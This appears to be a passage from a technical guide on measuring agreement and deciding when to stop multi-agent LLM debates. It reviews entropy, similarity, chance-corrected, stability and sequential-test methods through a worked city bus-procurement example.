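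Grouping treats each pair of answers as either the same or different, but some scores use degrees of similarity instead. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one family of these scores that treats the answers as points in a network, and another that uses a kernel, a matrix of similarities with certain mathematical properties.

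In the network version, the link between two answers has a weight between 0 and 1, such as the average of the NLI model's entailment probabilities in the two directions. The program computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how tightly the points are connected, and then

$$U = \sum_i \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_i).$$

If the answers form clean groups, $U$ equals the number of groups; otherwise, it can fall between whole numbers. For the answers 60%, 65% and 70%, $U$ is 1.5 if a match gets full weight, a mismatch gets none, and each answer counts as matching itself. This value is reasonable because greedy grouping sorts these answers into one group or two, depending on their order.

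Kernel language entropy scales the similarity matrix so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, then computes their entropy as if each eigenvalue were the share of answers in one group. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The score falls smoothly from 0.69 for unrelated answers to 0 for identical ones, and is 0.20 at a similarity of 0.9.

These scores remove the arbitrary boundary between groups, but they are only as accurate as the similarities used to compute them. If an embedding model gave a claim and its negation a similarity of 0.98, the kernel entropy would be about 0.06, which looks like near-perfect agreement.

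In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that this is the field's main problem. They separate each method into a comparator, which scores pairs, and an aggregator, which combines the scores. Researchers have mostly invented new aggregators and used existing comparators. In the paper's tests, an ordinary embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs consisting of a correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed, while an NLI model gave only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length.

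A replacement comparator reads the question along with each answer. To create its training data, a model answered questions repeatedly, and a judge marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. Training then moved pairs of correct answers closer together and correct and incorrect answers farther apart. Using the new comparator in existing methods, including semantic entropy and kernel language entropy, improved error prediction in 120 of 126 tests. The best combination had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest older method.

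They were testing their own comparator, and its training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is plausible for capital cities but not for bus plans, where several different recommendations may be defensible. Still, the improvement was so consistent across aggregators that a builder with limited time should probably work on the comparisons before trying a more sophisticated score.

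### Grouping by embedding

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the groups but replaces the NLI model. It embeds each answer together with its question, then groups them using K-medoids, which builds each group around one of the actual answers. Reading that central answer is an easier way to see what the group means than checking a list of NLI verdicts.

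The number of groups isn't known in advance, so the program tries several. It rejects any arrangement in which a group is too loose, then looks for one with compact, well-separated groups, avoiding extra groups that bring little improvement. Merging different meanings makes the entropy too low, and splitting paraphrases makes it too high. The results were competitive with NLI grouping on short factual answers from older models, but the method needed two thresholds tuned separately for each model and dataset, using questions with known answers.

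The method is also a poor fit for deciding when a debate has ended. As described, it puts all the answers in one group only if their embeddings are practically identical, and otherwise divides them into two or more groups. Three agents who agree in different words would apparently never count as unanimous. This does little harm when ranking questions by uncertainty, since only the relative scores matter, but a stopping rule has to detect complete agreement.

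### Correcting for small samples

Ten answers from a model may not include everything it could say, so count-based entropy tends to be too low. McCabe and colleagues adapt a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If $n$ answers fall into $k$ groups and $f_1$ of those groups contain a single answer, one estimate of the total number of meanings is

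$$\hat S = \frac{kn}{n-f_1}.$$

When many meanings appear in only one answer each, more answers would probably reveal new meanings. For the 3-1-1 split, the estimated total is $3 \times 5/(5-2) = 5$ meanings, two more than appeared. A related correction, the Chao-Shen estimator, raises the entropy from 0.95 to about 1.49.

The formula fails if every answer is different, because $n-f_1$ is then zero, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with the network score $U$. They tested the combined version on ten answers per question, treating the entropy of 100 answers as the true value. It had a smaller average squared error than the uncorrected entropy for all 20 pairings of model and dataset. On one set of biomedical questions, the error for a Gemma model fell from 1.64 to 0.78.

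This correction is useful when a builder samples each agent many times, but unsuitable when each agent answers once. The city wants to know whether A, B and C agree, and there is no unseen fourth agent to account for. For a 2-1 split among three agents, the formula estimates three meanings, although the debate contains only two.

### Correcting for chance

Agents can also agree by luck. If two agents each answer "yes" to 90% of yes-or-no questions and otherwise ignore the question, they will agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if the same answers were shuffled at random, $D_e$:

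$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

It can handle any number of agents, even when some answers are missing. It can also treat some disagreements as larger than others, which matters when the answers lie on a scale.

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study by the fact-checking company Lenz, shows how much the choice of measure can affect how far models appear to agree. Five leading models from different companies rated 1,000 claims from Lenz's users on a five-point scale from "True" to "False". They were unanimous on only 37% of the 997 claims for which all five gave usable verdicts, but alpha was 0.77, which indicates fairly strong agreement. The study used an ordinal version of alpha, which counts "True" against "Mostly True" as a smaller disagreement than "True" against "False".

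Much of the disagreement was indeed small. On 40% of the claims, the furthest-apart verdicts were one step from each other, so with a tolerance of one step the models would have agreed on 77%. On 23% they were at least two steps apart, and on 3% one model answered "True" and another "False". A headline figure of 63% disagreement is therefore accurate but depends heavily on the scale. (The study has no answer key, so it measures only agreement.)

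A program can't use alpha to decide when to end a debate, because estimating how much agreement to expect by chance takes many questions. Alpha can also be low when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose two agents both answer "yes" to 90 questions out of 100 and disagree on the other ten, each saying "no" to five. They agree 90% of the time, but alpha is about −0.05, because agents who say "yes" so often would agree about as much by chance. A builder comparing two panels should report raw agreement alongside alpha.

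### Larger panels rarely agree completely

Adding agents makes complete agreement less likely, even if every agent is good. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns voters who each have a better than even chance of choosing the right one of two answers. If they judge independently, the majority becomes more reliable as their number grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that someone who sees the individual votes will also see more disagreement. If each of $K$ agents is right with probability $p$, and $q = 1-p$, the chance that they don't all agree is

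$$1 - p^K - q^K.$$

They also calculate how often there are at least two votes on each side, which they call visible dissent. For agents who are right 90% of the time, their model gives:

| Agents | At least one dissents | At least two on each side | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | Impossible | 97.2% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% | Over 99.999% |

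Disagreement grows faster when the agents are less accurate. If their accuracy is below 80%, visible dissent becomes more likely than a correct majority once the group is large enough, which takes 14 agents at 70% accuracy and six at 60%.

Requiring unanimity will therefore keep a large panel talking long after its majority has become reliable. A fixed entropy threshold, by contrast, becomes more lenient as the panel grows. One dissenter gives an entropy of 0.64 among three agents, 0.50 among five and 0.20 among 20, so the same threshold can require unanimity in a small panel but allow a dissenter in a large one. Stating the rule in votes, such as "at most one dissenter among five", is clearer.

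These calculations fit the first round best, before the agents have read one another's answers. They also assume two possible answers, one of them correct, and agents whose mistakes are independent. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, correlated mistakes made visible dissent less common, so a panel can look more united because its members tend to be wrong at the same time.

A narrow vote is weaker evidence than a wide one. With 14 agents who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Sasahara and colleagues also recommend keeping a minority's warning visible if it points to a serious risk. After round 2 of the bus debate, A is the only dissenter under the contract rule, and it dissents because of the grid connection. A program that reports only "two of three agree", or 0.64, would omit A's warning.

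## Stopping when the answers no longer change

A score for one round shows how divided the agents are, but not whether they are still changing their minds. In round 2 of the bus debate, A changed its answer from converting the whole fleet to converting about two thirds of it, so it may well change its answer again in round 3. B and C repeated their answers word for word.

Researchers who poll people faced this problem before language models did. In the Delphi method, a coordinator puts a question to a panel of experts, sends them a summary of the replies, and asks them to answer again, often over several rounds. In 1979, Dajani, Sincoff and Talley argued that the coordinator should check whether the answers are stable before checking whether they agree, because the answers can stop changing while the panel is still divided.

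For a debate between models, the two checks give four possible results:

| | The agents' claims match | The agents' claims differ |
|---|---|---|
| **No agent has changed its claim** | Convergence: stop and report the agreement | Stable split: stop and report the dispute, or bring in something new |
| **Some agent is still changing its claim** | The agreement may not last: run another round | The debate is still having an effect: continue |

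If the models settle into different answers, a program that checks only for agreement will continue the debate until the round cap. It would stop sooner if it checked only whether the answers had stopped changing, but it might then report the split as a consensus.

### Measuring how far a draft has moved

The simplest stability check embeds each new draft and measures its cosine distance from the previous one. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this on a pair of agents, a writer that drafts an answer and a critic that comments on it. If $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the embedding of draft $t$, the distance is

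$$d_t = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_t, \mathbf{e}_{t-1}),$$

and the loop stops after two consecutive distances below 0.06, or after six rounds in any case. Requiring two small distances instead of one guards against stopping on a single quiet round.

The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires the model to combine facts from several passages. One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the correct answer is no. The quality score in this trace runs from 0 to 1 and combines four ratings from a judge model.

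| Round | Words in the draft | Distance from the previous draft | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The rule stops the debate after round 4. Between rounds 3 and 4 the draft grew by 52 words, nearly half its length, yet the distance was only 0.007. The extra words may be padding if the question is yes-or-no, but in a bus plan 52 words are more than enough to add a condition.

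Shrivastava then compared several stopping rules on the same drafts for 60 test questions. Token counts and quality are relative to running all six rounds, which took about 11,070 tokens per question and scored 0.670.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small distances in a row | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always stop after round 3 | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always stop after round 1 | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
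| Distance, critic's approval and a quality judge combined | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but this doesn't show that it detected convergence. Stopping after round 1 saved 86%, and it was the only practical rule that a formal test showed to be no more than 0.02 worse than six rounds. If the first draft is already as good as the sixth, any rule that stops early will look successful. Shrivastava acknowledges that HotpotQA answers are short and that one draft is often enough, so a fair test would need questions where revision improves the answer.

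The threshold was also easy to meet. Of the 300 distances measured on the test questions, 80% were below 0.06 and the median was 0.022. The critic's approval, by contrast, was too hard to obtain, and a rule that waited for it ran all six rounds on every question.

The combined rule stopped earliest of the adaptive rules but cost more than twice as much as never stopping early, because it called the judge in every round to check whether quality had stopped rising. The last row of the table suggests that a run often contains a much better draft, but part of that gap is probably not real, because the judge was a small, noisy model and picking the highest of six noisy scores will favour drafts that scored well by chance.

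### The distance rule in the bus debate

Shrivastava's rule follows one text. A debate has one text per agent, so the natural extension computes a distance $d_{i,t}$ between each agent $i$'s latest answer and its previous one. In round 2 the distance is exactly 0 for B and C. A's answer has changed, and we'll assume, for illustration, that its distance is 0.15.

The average of these distances is 0.05, which is below the threshold, so a program that averages would treat round 2 as quiet even though A has just cut the number of buses it recommends by a third. Taking the largest distance, 0.15, is safer. If all three agents then repeat themselves, a program that averages stops after round 3, and one that takes the largest distance stops after round 4.

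Neither program has determined whether the agents agree. After round 2, A, B and C agree under the budget rule and disagree under the contract rule, but the distances are the same in both cases. The distance of 0 for B and C also gives no information about the grid upgrade, which neither mentions.

A small distance between embeddings doesn't guarantee that an agent has kept its position, since negating a claim or changing a number in it barely changes the embedding. A better check is to compare each agent's new claim with its old one, using the same method and written rule that the program uses to compare claims from different agents. With three agents, this adds at most three comparisons per round, and none for an agent that repeats its claim exactly.

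This check can still miss gradual change. If an agent recommends 60%, then 64%, then 68%, each step is within a tolerance of 5 points, but the total change is 8. The program should also compare the latest claim with the one that started the quiet period.

### Tracking the verdicts of the whole panel

Another approach ignores the wording and watches how the agents' verdicts are distributed. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, had seven copies of a model debate for up to ten rounds. The tasks had a fixed set of possible verdicts, such as which of two replies to a user is better. After each round, their program

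1. counts how many of the seven agents are correct on each question in the dataset,
2. fits a curve to those counts,
3. measures how far the curve has moved since the previous round,
4. stops once the movement has been below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds.

An ordinary binomial distribution would assume that an agent has the same chance of being right on every question. A Beta-Binomial distribution lets that chance vary. Hu and colleagues mix two of them, so that the curve can have one hump for questions that nearly all the agents get right and another for questions that nearly all get wrong. With $S_t$ for the number of correct agents in round $t$ and $k=7$ agents, the model is

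$$S_t \sim w_t\,\mathrm{BB}(k,\alpha_{1},\beta_{1}) + (1-w_t)\,\mathrm{BB}(k,\alpha_{2},\beta_{2}),$$

where $w_t$ is the weight of the first hump and each pair of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ sets the shape of one hump. The program estimates all five numbers afresh in every round.

The fitted model implies a distribution for $\psi$, the chance that an agent is right. If $F_t(\psi)$ is the probability, in round $t$, that this chance is no higher than $\psi$, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two successive curves:

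$$D_t = \max_{0\le\psi\le 1} |F_t(\psi) - F_{t-1}(\psi)|.$$

A threshold of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points. Requiring two rounds below that threshold mattered for Gemini 2.0 Flash on one set of image questions, where the statistic fell below 0.05 by round 3, rose again, and did not settle until round 6.

Depending on the model and dataset, the adaptive rule stopped after two to eight rounds and was at most 1.03 points less accurate than running all ten. But for Gemini, it was only 0.03 to 0.61 points more accurate than a fixed limit of three rounds, well within standard errors of about 2 to 6 points. The paper says that the adaptive rule used fewer rounds on average than the fixed limit, but its figures show four to eight rounds on every dataset.

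The threshold also affects when the debate stops. On JudgeBench, a set of paired answers for testing judges, a threshold of 0.01 did not stop the debate within ten rounds, while 0.05 stopped it after six rounds and 0.20 stopped it after four.

#### What it would take to use this on prose

The method as published can't be used to decide when to stop a live debate. It counts correct agents, which requires an answer key, and a debate is unnecessary if the answers are already known. The method also produces one stopping round for a whole dataset, but the city wants to know whether its own debate has settled.

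A distribution over many questions can stay the same while individual debates change completely. Suppose that between two rounds the agents go from all right to all wrong on ten questions, and from all wrong to all right on ten others. The counts for the whole dataset are unchanged, so the statistic is 0, even though the agents switched their answers in all 20 debates.

To follow one debate in prose, the program first needs something to count. It could sort the claims into groups by meaning and record the share of agents in each group. It would have to recognise each group again in the next round, even if every agent had reworded its claim. Since the groups have no natural order, the program can't use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and would need a measure such as

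$$V_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_{c,t} - p_{c,t-1}|,$$

where $p_{c,t}$ is group $c$'s share in round $t$. The result runs from 0 for no change in the shares to 1 for a complete change.

With three agents, this measure is as coarse as semantic entropy. If one agent switches from one existing group to another, $V_t$ is 0.33, so a threshold of 0.05 is met only if the shares haven't changed at all. If two agents swap positions, the shares stay the same and $V_t$ is 0, although both agents have changed their views since the previous round.

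Hu and colleagues' method is more useful for choosing a round cap in advance. A city that runs many similar debates could count how many agents were in the largest group in each round of its past debates, which requires no answer key. If those counts usually stop changing after round 4, four rounds is a reasonable cap for the next debate, though that debate still needs its own test for agreement.

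### Swaps and deadlocks

A program can also look for particular patterns in each agent's sequence of answers. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, did this for debates between two agents built on different models. If the two initial answers are identical, the system accepts them. Otherwise the agents debate, and the program watches for two signs that they are getting nowhere. They may keep swapping answers, each persuaded by the other, or both may keep repeating their own. With $y_{i,t}$ for agent $i$'s answer in round $t$, the checks are

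$$\text{swap:}\quad y_{1,t}=y_{2,t-1}\ \text{ and }\ y_{2,t}=y_{1,t-1},$$

$$\text{deadlock:}\quad y_{1,t}=y_{1,t-1}\ \text{ and }\ y_{2,t}=y_{2,t-1},$$

applied only while the two answers differ. Each pattern has a counter, which goes up by one whenever the pattern occurs and returns to zero when it is broken. The debate ends when either counter reaches two. Five new agents then vote on the answer. Two of them haven't seen the debate and three have read a summary of it.

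A school maths problem shows how the deadlock check works. Mike has three pen pals left, writes each of them two five-page replies a week, and takes six minutes a page. One agent says he spends 6 hours a week writing and the other says 3. Both repeat their answers in the next two rounds, so the counter reaches two and the program calls the vote. Four of the five new agents choose 3, which is correct.

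In the published example of a swap, two agents debate the age of a phone. One starts with 12 years and the other with 8, the correct answer. In round 1 each says it agrees with the other, so they exchange answers. The example then lists the same answers for round 2 as for round 1, but calls this another swap. By the formula it is the first step of a deadlock, so presumably the listing is wrong and the agents actually exchanged answers again.

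Liu and colleagues tested the system with these checks switched off. On MMLU, the checks cut average token use from 2,753 to 1,977 and raised accuracy from 86.02% to 86.30%. On GPQA, which is harder, average token use fell from 4,180 to 3,724 and accuracy rose from 51.52% to 54.04%. The accuracy gains come to about four questions out of 1,474 and five out of 198, so the token savings are better supported than the accuracy gains.

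Some of the deadlocks may come from the instruction in the debate prompt to change an answer only if the agent finds a specific error in its own reasoning, and to keep the answer if unsure. This is a sensible defence against agents that defer too readily, but an agent that repeats its answer may just be following this instruction.

The two checks don't catch every unproductive debate. On one astronomy question, the two agents answered B and D, then D and B, then A and D, then C and B. After the single swap, the answers followed no pattern, and the debate ended only when it reached the round cap. Three agents can repeat themselves in more ways, because the first can adopt the second's answer while the second adopts the third's and the third adopts the first's. A more general check records every agent's answer and looks for a round in which all the answers match those of an earlier round. Since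 models answer with some randomness, one repeat doesn't prove that the debate is stuck, but two in a row are a good reason to stop.

Liu and colleagues used only numbers and option letters, which a program can check for an exact match. For prose, each equals sign in the formulas has to be replaced by a judgement of whether two claims are equivalent under the city's rule. Errors in that judgement then affect the counters. For example, if a comparison method treats a harmless rewording as a change of position, it resets the deadlock counter, and a stuck debate continues.

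### Why texts can grow alike without settling anything

All these checks rely on the assumption that agents have resolved the question once their answers stop changing. But agents that read each other's text also pick up each other's phrases, whether or not they have resolved it.

Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models tried to label the main theme of an online comment. They used 500 long comments whose toxicity human annotators had disagreed about, and each discussion lasted one to five rounds. The labels usually became more alike in wording. With five models and a prompt that defined the task in detail, the average ROUGE-L between models' final labels was 0.62 after one round and 0.72 after four. With a prompt that asked for a social scientist's perspective, the average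 rose only from 0.28 to 0.32.

They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the labels' embeddings, roughly the number of independent ways the labels vary. It fell from 7.9 to 0.6 with three models and from 7.7 to 0.4 with five, but hardly changed with two (13.6 to 13.1). Most of the fall happened in the first exchange. Average cosine similarity rose only slightly over the same discussions, so a program that tracked similarity would have missed most of this change. The exact values deserve some caution because a dimension below 1 is hard to interpret, and the estimate depends on distances between neighbouring points, which shrink to zero when models give identical labels.

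In one discussion, five models began with different readings of a comment about urban policy, including "Criticizing Enabling Culture", "Misguided Compassion" and "Compassion Fatigue & Blaming Policy", and ended with the same label, "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". Every test for agreement would correctly accept five identical labels. But the discussion left open whether the comment was mainly about misplaced kindness or bad policy. The shared label touches on both and drops the point about enabling. In another discussion, the models settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which kept the main idea of their earlier labels. Parfenova and colleagues present the two cases as illustrations and don't report how common each kind is.

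The bus agents could do the same by all adopting "a phased transition, subject to infrastructure readiness". Their answers would be identical and stable, but the city still wouldn't know how many buses to buy or whether the plan depends on the grid upgrade. The required line with a single percentage prevents part of this, because an agent can't fill it with a phrase. The program can also keep a list of contradictions from earlier rounds and, before accepting an agreement, check which side of each one the final answer takes. If the answer takes neither side, that dispute is still open.

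Language models' text may also stop changing much when the models have nothing to agree about. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic or goal. They ran three such conversations with each of five models and compared the embeddings of successive ten-round blocks. The conversations moved away from their starting point early on, and then the distance levelled off. On average, the text of the last 500 rounds was at a cosine distance of only 0.19 from the first ten rounds, although the models kept using new words. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely.

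Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways of restoring variety, including mixing different models and training a model to produce diverse output, and none worked reliably. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, about 36 times as large, but its distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. A single model that kept responding to its own text levelled off in the same way.

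These conversations differ greatly from a debate that has a definite question and lasts three or four rounds, but they still undermine the idea that falling distances are evidence of a settled dispute. The meaning of the text came to change very little both in the conversations, which had no question to settle, and when a model talked to itself, with nobody to persuade.

### Stopping the bus debate

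For the city, the program can check stability claim by claim. After each round, it records whether each agent's claim matches that agent's previous claim and whether the agents' claims match one another. Both checks use the rule that the officials wrote.

Under the budget rule, all three agents agree after round 2, but A has only just reached its position. Another round takes three model calls and shows whether A stays there. If none of the three agents changes position, the program stops and reports convergence. Waiting longer is hard to justify for a budget estimate, especially since extra rounds can make a settled answer worse.

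Under the contract rule, A disagrees with B and C about the grid condition. If no agent changes its answer in rounds 3 and 4, the deadlock counter reaches two and the program stops. A vote by new agents makes sense for a maths problem, where one of the answers is right. Here it is more useful to tell the procurement officer that two agents advise an unconditional commitment, one advises a commitment that depends on the grid upgrade, and none has changed its answer for two rounds.

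Instead of wasting rounds 3 and 4 waiting for the agents to repeat themselves, the program can use round 3 to ask all three its question about the grid upgrade, and start the deadlock counter only after they have answered. If B still recommends 65% after being asked directly, its unchanged answer is much stronger evidence of its position than the identical text it produced in round 2.

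## Stopping when the agreement score is high enough

A program can score the agents' agreement after each round and stop the debate once the score passes a threshold. This rule takes one line of code, and several open-source tools use a version of it, often with a threshold of about 0.85. But 0.85 represents different levels of agreement on different scales, and checking after every round gives the program several chances to stop by mistake.

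### Where 0.85 comes from

AI Counsel is an open-source tool in which models from different companies debate a question for up to five rounds. According to its troubleshooting guide, *Convergence Detection Debugger*, the tool by default labels a debate "converged" when the similarity is at least 0.85 for every participant in two consecutive rounds. If any participant falls below 0.40, the status is "diverging", and anything in between is "refining".

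The program compares each model's answer with its own answer from the previous round, as Shrivastava did with successive drafts. This measures stability, so three models that keep repeating three incompatible answers would each score 1, and the program would classify them as converged.

A fourth status, "impasse", is supposed to cover this case. In *Why AI Deliberation Beats Parallel Opinions*, Harrison says the tool he wrote detects stable disagreement and stops early. But the guide defines an impasse as a similarity below 0.40 that lasts for at least two rounds, and a model scores that low only if it keeps rewriting its answer. Votes partly make up for this, because the tally replaces the similarity status when the models vote. A 2-1 split then becomes a "majority decision". The program also merges similar vote options, so the number of options depends on the merging threshold, which was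 0.70 in one version of the tool and is 0.85 in a later one.

The same 0.85 also applies to whichever similarity measure the user happens to have installed. The guide gives two sentences that make nearly the same claim, "I prefer TypeScript for type safety and better tooling" and "TypeScript is better because it has types and good IDE support", and lists the score to expect from each measure:

| Measure | Expected similarity | Status at the default settings |
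|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | 75–85% | Refining, or just converged |
| TF-IDF (shared words, with rare words counting more) | 50–65% | Refining |
| Word overlap | 30–45% | Diverging or refining |

Even these figures seem to be estimates. The two sentences share three of their 17 distinct words, so their word overlap is 18% by the usual definition.

Other tools use similar thresholds. RobotLab, a Ruby library, also defaults to 0.85, but applies it to the cosine similarity of word counts. If the program counts every word, "The new grid connection will be ready by 2028" and the same sentence with "not" added score 0.95 and count as agreement. mcp-consensus defaults to an agreement threshold of 0.8 and a maximum of five rounds. Counsel's *Peak quality at three overrides* describes a template for compliance audits with a threshold of 0.85.

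These numbers seem to have been chosen by convention more than by measurement. If a threshold of 0.95 is too strict, AI Counsel's guide advises lowering it to between 0.80 and 0.85 "for practical convergence". A lower threshold makes debates stop more often, but not necessarily at the right time.

A better way to choose a threshold is to have people label rounds from past debates as settled or unsettled under the written rule, then count the false stops and missed stops each candidate threshold would cause. (Conformal prediction is a more formal way to set a threshold from labelled examples.) The resulting threshold applies only to that similarity measure, rule and kind of question, so the city would need one threshold for the budget rule and another for the contract rule, even though the agents' answers are the same.

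### Checking after every round

Suppose the city's detector has been tuned so that it mistakes an unsettled round for a settled one 10% of the time. That sounds tolerable, but the program runs the detector after every round, and one mistake ends the debate. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a false stop within $r$ unsettled rounds is

$$1-(1-0.10)^r,$$

which is 41% for five rounds. To keep the total at 10% over five rounds, the detector could be wrong only about 2% of the time in each.

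Requiring two positive results in a row helps a great deal, at least on paper:

| Unsettled rounds checked | Chance of a false stop if one positive result is enough | If two in a row are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 4% |
| 8 | 57% | 6% |

This makes the debate longer. If the detector detects a settled round 90% of the time, the average wait after the agents settle rises from 1.1 rounds to 2.3.

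The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. When B and C repeat their answers word for word, a judge that misread them in round 2 will probably misread them again in round 3. If mistakes always repeat, the chance of a false stop is 10% whether the rule requires one positive result or two in a row. Real debates presumably fall between full independence and constant repetition, so requiring two in a row is worth doing, but it will reduce false stops by far less than a factor of ten.

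### Adding up the evidence

A program can add up the evidence from all the rounds so far instead of testing each round separately. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, does this. It compares two hypotheses as observations arrive and stops as soon as the evidence for either is strong enough. Morandi (2026) applies the test to debate in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. After each round, a judge model reads the agents' latest positions and returns a score $s$ from 0 to 1 for how far they agree. The program then calculates how much more likely that score would be if the agents had agreed than if they hadn't.

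To answer, it needs to know which scores the judge tends to give in each case. Morandi describes both cases with Beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. Let $f_1$ be the distribution of scores when the agents have agreed, with parameters $a_1$ and $b_1$, and let $f_0$ be the distribution when they haven't, with $a_0$ and $b_0$. The evidence from one round is the log-likelihood ratio

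$$\lambda(s) = \ln\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} = \ln\frac{\mathrm{B}(a_0,b_0)}{\mathrm{B}(a_1,b_1)} + (a_1-a_0)\ln s + (b_1-b_0)\ln(1-s),$$

where $\mathrm{B}$ is the Beta function, which makes the area under each curve equal 1. A positive value favours agreement and a negative value counts against it. After every round the program

1. gets a score from the judge,
2. adds $\lambda(s)$ to a running total $\Lambda$,
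3. stops and reports consensus if $\Lambda \ge \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$,
4. stops and reports no consensus if $\Lambda \le \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$,
5. otherwise runs another round, up to a cap of eight, at which it returns its best answer and marks it as capped.

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of reporting consensus when there is none, and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of reporting no consensus when there is one. With both at 5%, the boundaries are $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ and $-2.94$, so the debate ends when the scores so far are at least 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Unlike the 10% in the previous example, these error rates cover the whole debate, however many times the program checks. They hold if the two distributions are right, the scores are independent from round to round, and the cap rarely ends the debate before a boundary is reached.

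Morandi works through an example with $f_0 = \text{Beta}(3.5, 6)$, which has a mean of 0.37, and $f_1 = \text{Beta}(6, 3)$, which has a mean of 0.67. The formula becomes

$$\lambda(s) = -0.577 + 2.5\ln s - 3\ln(1-s).$$

| Judge's score in round 1 | Evidence $\lambda(s)$ | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −3.93 | Stops: no consensus |
| 0.45 | −0.78 | Continues |
| 0.52 | About 0 | Continues |
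| 0.65 | +1.50 | Continues |
| 0.78 | +3.34 | Stops: consensus |
| 0.85 | +4.71 | Stops: consensus |

(The paper gives 3.50 for a score of 0.78 and puts the neutral score at about 0.55, but its formula gives 3.34 and 0.52, which lead to the same decisions.) A single score of 0.65 isn't enough for consensus, but if the judge gives 0.65 again in round 2, the total reaches 2.99 and the program reports consensus.

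The number of rounds depends on how well the judge's scores distinguish agreement from disagreement. When the agents have agreed, the average evidence per round is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ from $f_0$ to $f_1$, a measure of how different the distributions are. With 5% errors, the expected number of rounds is roughly $2.65/D$. In the example, $D$ is 1.99, which predicts 1.3 rounds. Simulated debates took 2.3, because a debate can't stop partway through a round and usually overshoots the boundary. If the judge gives similar scores whether or not the agents agree, $D$ is close to zero and the debate will nearly always run to the cap.

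### What the simulation shows

Morandi first tested the rule on simulated scores drawn from the two distributions. With the parameters above, it took 2.38 rounds on average and reached the right verdict 98.3% of the time. A rule that stopped at the first score of 0.85 or more took 6.79 rounds and was right 79.5% of the time.

According to the paper, the parameters came from a search for values that would bring the average number of rounds to a planned figure, so the 2.38 rounds are not really a finding. The comparison also puts the threshold at a disadvantage. In the simulated debates where the agents had agreed, the average score was only 0.67, and by the formula just 11% of scores would reach the threshold of 0.85. This illustrates well the problem with borrowing a threshold from another scale, but it doesn't show that the sequential test beats a threshold fitted to the same scores.

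### The test with real models

Morandi then tested the rule on 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 200 from MMLU. The agents were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. Morandi compared the rule with a single round followed by a majority vote, and with a debate that always ran for five rounds.

| Questions | Procedure | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
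|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | One round, then a vote | 99.0% | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 5.00 | 15.0 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.1 |
| MMLU | One round, then a vote | 94.4% | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 5.00 | 15.0 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 32.0 |

On GSM8K the test ended 98% of debates after one round and used about a quarter as many calls as the five-round debate. On MMLU it reached the cap on 99.5% of questions and used twice as many. No difference in accuracy within either set is statistically significant. With about 200 questions, the margin of error on a difference is around 4 points.

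Stopping early on GSM8K saved calls compared with a longer debate, but not compared with a plain majority vote. One round takes four calls, three for the agents and one for the judge, and a debate that stops there ends before any agent has read another's answer. In effect, the program took a majority vote of three independent answers, with one extra call for the judge. The plain vote got 99.0% with three calls. The two-point gap between them is probably luck, since both procedures nearly always returned the majority of the first answers. Multi-round debate didn't help on either set of questions, so any rule that stopped after the first round would have looked good.

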